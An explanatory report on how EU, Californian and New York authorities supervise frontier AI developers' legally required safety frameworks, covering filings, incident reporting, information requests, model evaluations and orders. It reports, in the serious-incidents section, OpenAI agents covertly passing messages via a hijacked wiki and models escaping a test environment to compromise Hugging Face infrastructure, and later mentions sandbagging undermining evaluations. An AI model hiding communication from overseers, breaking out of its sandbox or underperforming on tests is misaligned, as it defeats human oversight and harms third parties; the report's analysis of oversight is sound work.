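# How Regulators Check That AI Developers Follow Legally Required Safety Frameworks

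## From voluntary safety frameworks to legal duties

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce the severe risks of its most capable models. These risks include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The leading AI companies first published such documents voluntarily. Since August 2025, the European Union and California have made them a legal requirement, directly or indirectly, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027.

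The EU's code of practice calls a developer's safety framework a "Safety and Security Framework", while the two American state laws call it a "frontier AI framework". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the latter as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), from the standpoint of a hypothetical developer. It begins with the identification and analysis of risks. A later version also includes sections on resources, risk culture, readiness for serious incidents, record keeping and updates to the framework itself.

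The working parts of a framework are its commitments. Suppose that a developer has published this one:

> Before releasing a model, we will test whether it can give a layperson substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it can, we will release it only after outside testers have spent two weeks trying to break its safeguards and have failed.

As long as this is only a published promise, the developer decides what it means and whether it has been kept, and can delete it. If a competitor launches early and management cuts the two weeks to three days, outsiders find out only if the company tells them or somebody leaks it, and no official has the job of asking. California's lawmakers gave a related reason for acting in the findings that open SB 53. They acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that not all of them gave information "consistent and sufficient"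 to protect the public. New York's lawmakers adopted the same finding almost word for word.

Under a supervised duty, the developer still writes its safety framework and largely chooses what to promise in it. But it must have a framework and follow it, and a public authority has the ongoing task of collecting information, checking compliance, ordering corrections and imposing penalties. "Supervision" here means that task. Authorities in the three jurisdictions differ considerably in how much of it they can carry out.

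### The three laws

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to a guide by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The Act calls such a company a "provider". The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and there is no revenue threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Only the European Commission may supervise and enforce these duties, and Article 88 requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The duties began to apply on 2 August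 2025, and the enforcement powers a year later.

The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Code is a voluntary text of July 2025 that providers may follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). A provider that has not signed is still subject to Article 55, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission intends to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute. Signing does not create a legal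 presumption that a provider complies with the Act, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes the framework duty directly. It applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including their risk thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and the dangers of using their own models internally. The two main authorities are the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives reports, and the Attorney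 General, who alone can sue for penalties. The duties and their enforcement both began on 1 January 2026. The law is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required an annual audit by an independent assessor, which SB 53 does not require.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that has California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same framework duty. The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A new office within the Department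 of Financial Services (DFS) will administer it, and the state's Attorney General can bring cases against companies that break their frameworks. Duties and enforcement both start on 1 January 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that another state standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

The EU and state thresholds differ. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls within the EU's presumption but outside both state laws. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns only $100 million a year faces the full EU duties for systemic-risk models. In California, it must publish a basic report on the model and notify OES of critical safety incidents, but it is not required to have a framework.

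The thresholds for coverage can also change. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its tools to narrow the group covered. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

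The laws also differ in the harms they address. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as weapons assistance or loss of control. The EU's "systemic risk" covers serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider that reuses its Californian framework for the EU may therefore omit some risks that EU law requires it to address.

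### Timeline, August 2025 to January 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission confirms the Code of Practice as a compliance tool and names the first signatories. |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. The Commission cannot yet enforce them. |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53. |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the first version of the RAISE Act. |
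| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amendment that gives the RAISE Act its final form. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate, order measures and impose fines take effect. |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect. |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, EU providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding informal exchanges with providers about how they meet their duties, known as technical compliance dialogues. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office still prefers to use these dialogues first, now that it has formal powers. The firm also notes that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company can therefore have a newer model under full supervision and an older one that is not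 yet subject to it.

### Four questions about an authority's powers

If the developer with the biological-weapons commitment releases its model after three days of outside testing instead of two weeks, what happens next depends on the answers to four questions.

- What does the authority receive without asking? A routine filing might give the length of the test, or it might say only that outside testers took part.
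- What can the authority demand? The test records would settle the matter, as might internal messages about the launch date or access to the model itself.
- What can the authority order? It might be able to make the developer finish the test, restrict the model in the meantime or take it off the market.
- What can the authority punish? The shortened test may be an offence in its own right, or the law may penalise only a missing document or a false statement about the test.

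The powers to obtain records, issue orders, and seek penalties serve different purposes, so a law's maximum fine is not enough to judge it by. An authority that can seek a penalty but cannot readily obtain records depends for evidence on employees, journalists, or whatever the company carelessly publishes. A penalty for inadequate testing may also arrive long after the model has reached millions of users, whereas an order to restrict the model could take effect while its safeguards are still in doubt.

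### Existence, adequacy and adherence

"Checking a safety framework" can mean checking that the document exists, that it is good enough, or that the company follows it. Each check requires different evidence.

The easiest thing to check is whether a framework exists. California and New York require developers to publish theirs on their websites, so anyone can look for the document and compare it with the statutory list of ten subjects. Redactions complicate this a little, because both states let developers remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted copy, so it can read more than the public can.

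Adequacy is a matter of technical judgement. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, a framework is adequate if its processes are appropriate for the risks of the company's models, both now and over the following 12 months. For the sample commitment, someone would have to decide whether two weeks of testing are enough and whether "substantial help" sets the bar in the right place. The EU and the states differ on whether the law requires a framework to be adequate. Article 55 contains a duty to mitigate systemic risks, so a provider could follow a weak framework fully and still breach the Act. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. A framework that promised only one afternoon of outside testing would probably still meet that requirement.

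New York's RAISE Act is worded somewhat more strictly, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, but the act sets no minimum level of safety either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The 2026 text contains no such prohibition.

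Whether a developer followed its framework is a question of fact, such as whether testers got the two weeks they were promised. The evidence is usually in records that only the company holds. The EU Code requires signatories to review their own conduct at least once a year after a model's release, record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and draw up a plan if further departures are likely. Under both state laws, a large frontier developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework.

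However, the developer can change the framework that the authority checks it against. Under both state laws, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the developer had formally replaced "two weeks" with "three days" before the release, and then published the change on time, it could argue that it had followed its framework throughout. The law would at least have required the developer to disclose the change, which the voluntary system did not.

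The wording of a commitment also affects how easily it can be enforced. A company can easily break a commitment to two weeks of outside testing, and a regulator with the right records can easily prove it, but a commitment to "appropriate testing" is hard to break and hard to prove broken. If regulators can check only whether companies follow their own frameworks, companies therefore have a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely, unless someone also has the authority to find a framework inadequate.

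## What developers must give the EU AI Office

To check whether a company kept its commitments, a regulator needs records of what the company promised and what it did. In the EU, providers write most of these records themselves and send them to the AI Office before and after a model's release. The Code of Practice sets most of the contents and deadlines.

### The legal duty and the Code

The legal duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires evaluations with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025) but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines, the framework and the Model Report all come from the Code's safety chapter.

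*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that, under the Act, only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal create a "presumption of conformity". Some commentators nevertheless credit the Code with creating one, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did in July 2025.

If a signatory sends a Model Report three days late, it breaks a voluntary commitment under the Code, but the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act to penalise it. The Act itself requires every provider to give notice of systemic-risk models and report serious incidents, so failing to do either would breach the Act.

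### From notification to release

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk criteria, or before training if it can foresee that the model will meet them. The provider can contest the classification in the same filing, for instance with evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities". The Commission is reviewing the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the number of companies that have to notify it may change.

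Providers submit this notification and the later documents through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The deadlines after the notification come from the European Commission's safety chapter and apply to signatories. "Release" here means placing the model on the EU market.

| Filing | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Two weeks after the model meets the criteria, or before training if the provider can foresee this |
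| Safety framework | Internal approval no later than four weeks after the notification and two weeks before release; delivery within five business days of approval |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report |
| Changes to either document | Five business days after internal approval |
| Routine update of the Model Report | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models |
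| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the provider learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | Every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

A signatory that used all the time available would approve its framework two weeks before releasing a model and deliver it to the AI Office a week later. The AI Office would then have one week to review the framework before the release.

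In the framework, the company must explain and justify how it decides that a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. At least one tier for each risk must be one that the model has not reached. The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed.

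Much of this can stay general, because the Code requires only a "high-level description" of processes and safeguards. The sample commitment on biological weapons defines its tier clearly enough, as substantial help to a layperson. But the company could leave the two weeks of outside testing out of its framework and still follow the Code's instructions for writing one.

### The Model Report

The Model Report contains the evidence on a particular model. A signatory must include:

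- a description of the model, its training, its different versions and its expected uses, with the principles it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message)
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
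- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the company ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards against misuse and theft, with the limitations of the safety measures
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no outside evaluator took part
- plans for developing the model over the next six months
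- anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as reasoning that humans find harder to read.

The justification for release is probably the most useful item for a supervisor, since it contains the company's own argument for releasing the model and the circumstances in which the company would consider that argument invalid. However, the AI Office might not see it until the day of release, because the Code does not provide for a review period or approval. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends the justification and the information on the risk landscape without delay.

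Signatories must also have the model tested by independent outside evaluators, meaning ones with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in the Model Report. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than a reference model that has already met the Code's conditions, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

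For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of an appropriate testing period, because evaluators need time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The sample commitment of two weeks would therefore be somewhat short, and three days would be hard to defend. The figure is not a strict minimum, however, and a provider could argue that a narrower test needs less time.

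The signatory must describe to the AI Office the access and other resources that outside evaluators received, unless it arranges for the evaluators to give the Office this information directly. A specific and honest description would include the length of the test, such as three days. If the signatory wrote only that evaluators had "appropriate time", the Office would need to ask how long they had.

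Signatories must also update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for release no longer holds, perhaps because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has caused a serious incident. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Signatories can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have stayed the same, or if they will release a more capable model within a month.

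Each new version of the report or the framework comes with a log of what changed and why. If the developer formally replaced "two weeks" with "three days" in its framework, the AI Office would receive the new text and the reason for the change within five business days of internal approval. The AI Office could also object to the change, because signatories commit to keeping their frameworks at least state of the art.

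### Serious incidents

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm. They run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

- Two days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days: a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out of secure storage
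- Ten days: a death
- Fifteen days: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

In its first report on a serious incident, the provider gives the dates, the harm, what it knows of the chain of events, and its response. It can submit a root cause analysis later. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

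In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take, but would not say when OpenAI had sent this one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

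It is also unclear which deadline applied. Nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm, so the incident did not clearly fit any of the Code's four categories. The reporting period cannot start until the provider notices an incident.

The other case concerns models that are not on the market. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it had never released. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident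 Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Signatories to the Code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, so they may have promised to report incidents that the Act does not oblige them to report.

### What a signature changes

Signatories benefit mainly from having a known standard, so they do not have to invent and defend their own method of compliance. The European Commission also allowed for a starting period, saying it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not implement all of them immediately after signing. It gave no end date for this leniency, although the argument for it weakens with time. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide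 whether to sign an updated text.

In September 2026, Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. Meta must report the measures it has taken for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with the Code's. It has also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

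Non-signatories such as Meta have more freedom over form and timing. Meta has not promised to deliver a Model Report by release, or to report a cybersecurity breach within five days. It must instead meet the Act's looser standard of "without undue delay". If the AI Office thinks Meta's alternative measures are too weak, it will have to argue from the general wording of Article 55, whereas with a signatory it can point to a specific measure the company accepted.

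A provider can also sign only some chapters of the Code, but it then loses the benefits of signing the others. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It must give the AI Office the same kinds of documents as OpenAI or Google, namely a framework, Model Reports and incident reports, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the 21 companies that signed the whole Code may have no safety documents to file, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of systemic-risk models.

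### Compliance dialogues and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers to assess compliance, answer questions and improve how companies assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them after 2 August 2026. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August.

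In informal exchanges, officials can ask engineers what an ambiguous test result means, and a company can correct a weak practice before anyone has to prove a breach. Companies may also offer more than the rules require. Before the formal powers applied, OpenAI planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and a cybersecurity version of it, according to MLex's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*.

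Outsiders can't judge the results of the dialogues, because the Commission's account of them doesn't name any practice that a company changed as a result. A company that answers evasively in a dialogue also doesn't risk the penalties that can follow an incomplete answer to a formal request.

Questions that affect several companies can go to the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. It aims to make sure that companies apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal-risk clauses", according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. These clauses in a provider's framework let it change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate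 safeguards.

Such a clause could decide the sample case. A company that cut its testing to three days because a rival had launched early might claim that its framework allowed this. The AI Office's position is therefore about whether frameworks are adequate. The Office stated that position at a meeting, without issuing a formal order, and did not define "exceptional". A company under commercial pressure has an interest in defining the word broadly.

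### Turning a vague measure into a checklist

Other parts of the Code need similar interpretation. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises it for giving too little guidance on how to turn its high-level requirements into a working risk management system. Almost any large company could claim to meet Measure 8.1, for example, which requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation, as suits their structure and complexity.

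The Code offers a more specific way to satisfy the measure. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

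The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It interprets the measure using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the measure's purpose, and practice in other safety-critical industries. It then gives providers a set of priorities and a detailed checklist.

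A checklist helps a supervisor because the answers can be checked. An official can ask for the committee's terms of reference, or find out whether the chief risk officer also runs product development. A checklist also leaves companies less room to claim that they understood the measure differently. But an organisation chart shows only who was supposed to object to a shortened test. To learn whether that person objected, and whether management listened, the AI Office would need minutes or messages from the time.

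### Confidential filings written by the provider

Almost all of this material stays out of public view. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities that receive it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is no riskier than an accepted reference model.

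CSET criticised these limits because they significantly reduce public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that several members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute.

There is still a good case for keeping Model Reports confidential. They may contain samples from tests on biological weapons and descriptions of how safeguards fail, which could help an attacker, and plans for the next six months of development, which would interest competitors. Confidentiality also makes fuller disclosure to the regulator possible. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, and they would have good reason to write less if the reports had to be public.

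This justifies secrecy for dangerous details and trade secrets, but not for everything in the filings. A company could disclose how many days outside testers had, or that it departed from its framework, without helping anyone build a weapon. The rule on summaries does not specifically require companies to publish either fact.

Confidentiality matters less if the AI Office can check the documents it receives, but providers control much of what goes into them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Code lets providers decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities and counted its refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, assuming the model could have done them. That was a cautious choice, because a company that counted refusals as failures would report a less capable,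 apparently safer model.

Signatories must explain how they scored their evaluations, so the AI Office should be able to spot this difference. Martino Lena's broader point still holds, because a company can present such a choice as a technical detail and give no reason for it. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make these judgements, and that providers explain their choice at each one. That would make companies easier to compare, but it would not show whether their explanations were true.

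The signatory's own yearly assessment, which records departures from the framework, is the most relevant document for checking adherence. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office their framework and its updates, but does not require them to send the assessment. They must still keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and provide evidence of adherence on request. An official can therefore ask for the records of a test, but would first need a reason to suspect that the company had shortened it.

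Some evidence does not depend entirely on the provider's account. The AI Office can ask for more random samples from evaluations and compare them with the company's conclusions. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than a reference model. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators might discover that a model's biological-weapons safeguards fail within an hour, but they would not learn from this that management had allowed three days of testing after promising two weeks.

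## What the EU can demand, order and fine

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a developer's internal records, run its own tests on a model, order the developer to change or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act give it these powers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it regulates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission published a draft for comment in March, and industry and civil society groups disagreed sharply about it.

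### What can start a case

The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. It can also monitor whether providers adhere to codes of practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 89*.

Downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build their own AI systems on another company's model, can also complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) warned that these companies often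 depend on the provider they would be complaining about, and that the provider could charge them more or cut off their access. Uuk wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default.

The final text has no such rule. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but under Article 9 of the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused provider's side may get access to them. A downstream company is also more likely to notice missing documentation than a shortened safety test.

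Researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users have no equivalent channel, because the European Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They can still write to the AI Office. But if a downstream provider's complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before closing them, and it doesn't have to hear anyone else at that point.

The Scientific Panel can itself raise safety concerns. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts to the panel for renewable 24-month terms. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for a systemic-risk model. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*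 requires support from at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of 60.

After an alert, the Commission may use any of its powers over models to assess the matter, but it does not have to. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well humans can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention an alert.

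### Information requests

Information requests are the easiest of these powers to use. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It does not need to suspect a breach. In the sample case, it could ask for the contract with the outside testers, the dates they had access to the model, and internal messages about the launch.

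A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not specify how long providers have to respond. A provider can ask for more time by giving reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

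Article 91 applies only to the provider. It does not let officials question employees, enter offices or demand records from outside testers. The provider searches its own files and decides which ones answer the request. The Commission can fine the provider for leaving out a damaging message only if it learns that the message exists.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider, a step named in the Act and separate from the informal technical compliance dialogues. The Office can use it again before asking for access to a model or requesting measures. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any access request (BSA, 2026), but the Commission left it optional.

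### Model evaluations

The AI Office may evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. In both cases, the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the Board first.

An evaluation could show that the sample model's safeguards are weak, which would be strong evidence that the company had not mitigated the risk. But the evaluation would not replace the company's records of the original test.

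The Act lets the Commission request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software normally uses a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation says what this may include:

- internal access and source code
- the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it
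- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while testers interact with the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The list is not exhaustive. Each access decision must specify the means, conditions and time limit, and may set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not delay the tests. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the provider must make sure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede it.

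BSA argued that access to weights goes beyond what an evaluation needs. Someone with the weights can retrain and repurpose the model, and the Code of Practice lets signatories give outside evaluators more limited access. Uuk defended the list, because testers with only API access can miss serious risks. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, for example, was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

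How much access an evaluation needs depends on what the testers want to find out. API access may be enough to check whether users can get past a safeguard, but testers may have to examine a model's internal workings to check whether it is hiding an ability. The regulation does not require the model's weights to leave the provider's premises, so testers could work on the provider's secure machines, which would reduce the risk of theft.

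Uuk also asked for the text to explicitly grant access to versions of a model without its safety measures, because safeguards can hide dangerous abilities. The final text does not mention these versions, but it requires access to everything necessary for the evaluation, which should cover them if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do.

BSA pointed out that many providers use other companies' cloud services and may have no right to give the Commission access to that infrastructure. Anyone can also host a model whose weights are public. BSA wanted providers to have to give access only to infrastructure they own or control, but the final regulation does not contain that limit.

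### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary for the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objected that providers need logs to protect systemic-risk models against cyberattacks, as Article 55 requires. If someone stole the weights during an unlogged evaluation, it would be harder to find out how. BSA proposed that the provider and the Commission agree on a logging method that protects both sides.

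The draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version says only "disable". The Commission can order this only where necessary, which leaves room for BSA's compromise. If a neutral party could keep a sealed log, for instance, the Commission would find it hard to justify having no log at all.

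### Who may test a model for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the Scientific Panel. Article 92 expressly allows appointments from the panel, although CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments on the ground that the Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models. A better objection is that an expert who had voted for an alert about a model could then test whether the alert was right.

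When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk also noted that the criteria focus on formal contracts and omit research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards, but proposed ignoring past ties to AI companies until August 2028 because so few people are qualified to do the work.

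The final regulation added two safeguards to the draft. Experts must declare their interests, as Uuk had asked, and providers may submit reasoned objections to an expert, as CCIA Europe had asked. The Commission may dismiss an expert over an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Experts must also maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The regulation does not stop them from taking a job with an AI provider afterwards.

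### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

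The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that does not comply risks a fine. They work better for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can switch those off. It cannot retrieve copies of weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate a model and mitigate its systemic risks. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and information for downstream providers, and Article 54 covers the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. The Commission cannot easily read the Article 55 duties into Articles 53 and 54, because Article 55 says that they apply "in addition to" the duties in those articles, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows.

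The Commission therefore appears to need an evaluation before it can order safety mitigations. If the sample developer admitted in writing that it tested its safeguards for three days instead of two weeks, point (a) would not let the Commission order the developer to finish the test. Under point (b), the AI Office would have to consult the Board, get access to the model, evaluate it and find a serious concern, while the model was on the market.

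The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not close this gap, because it left Article 93 unchanged.

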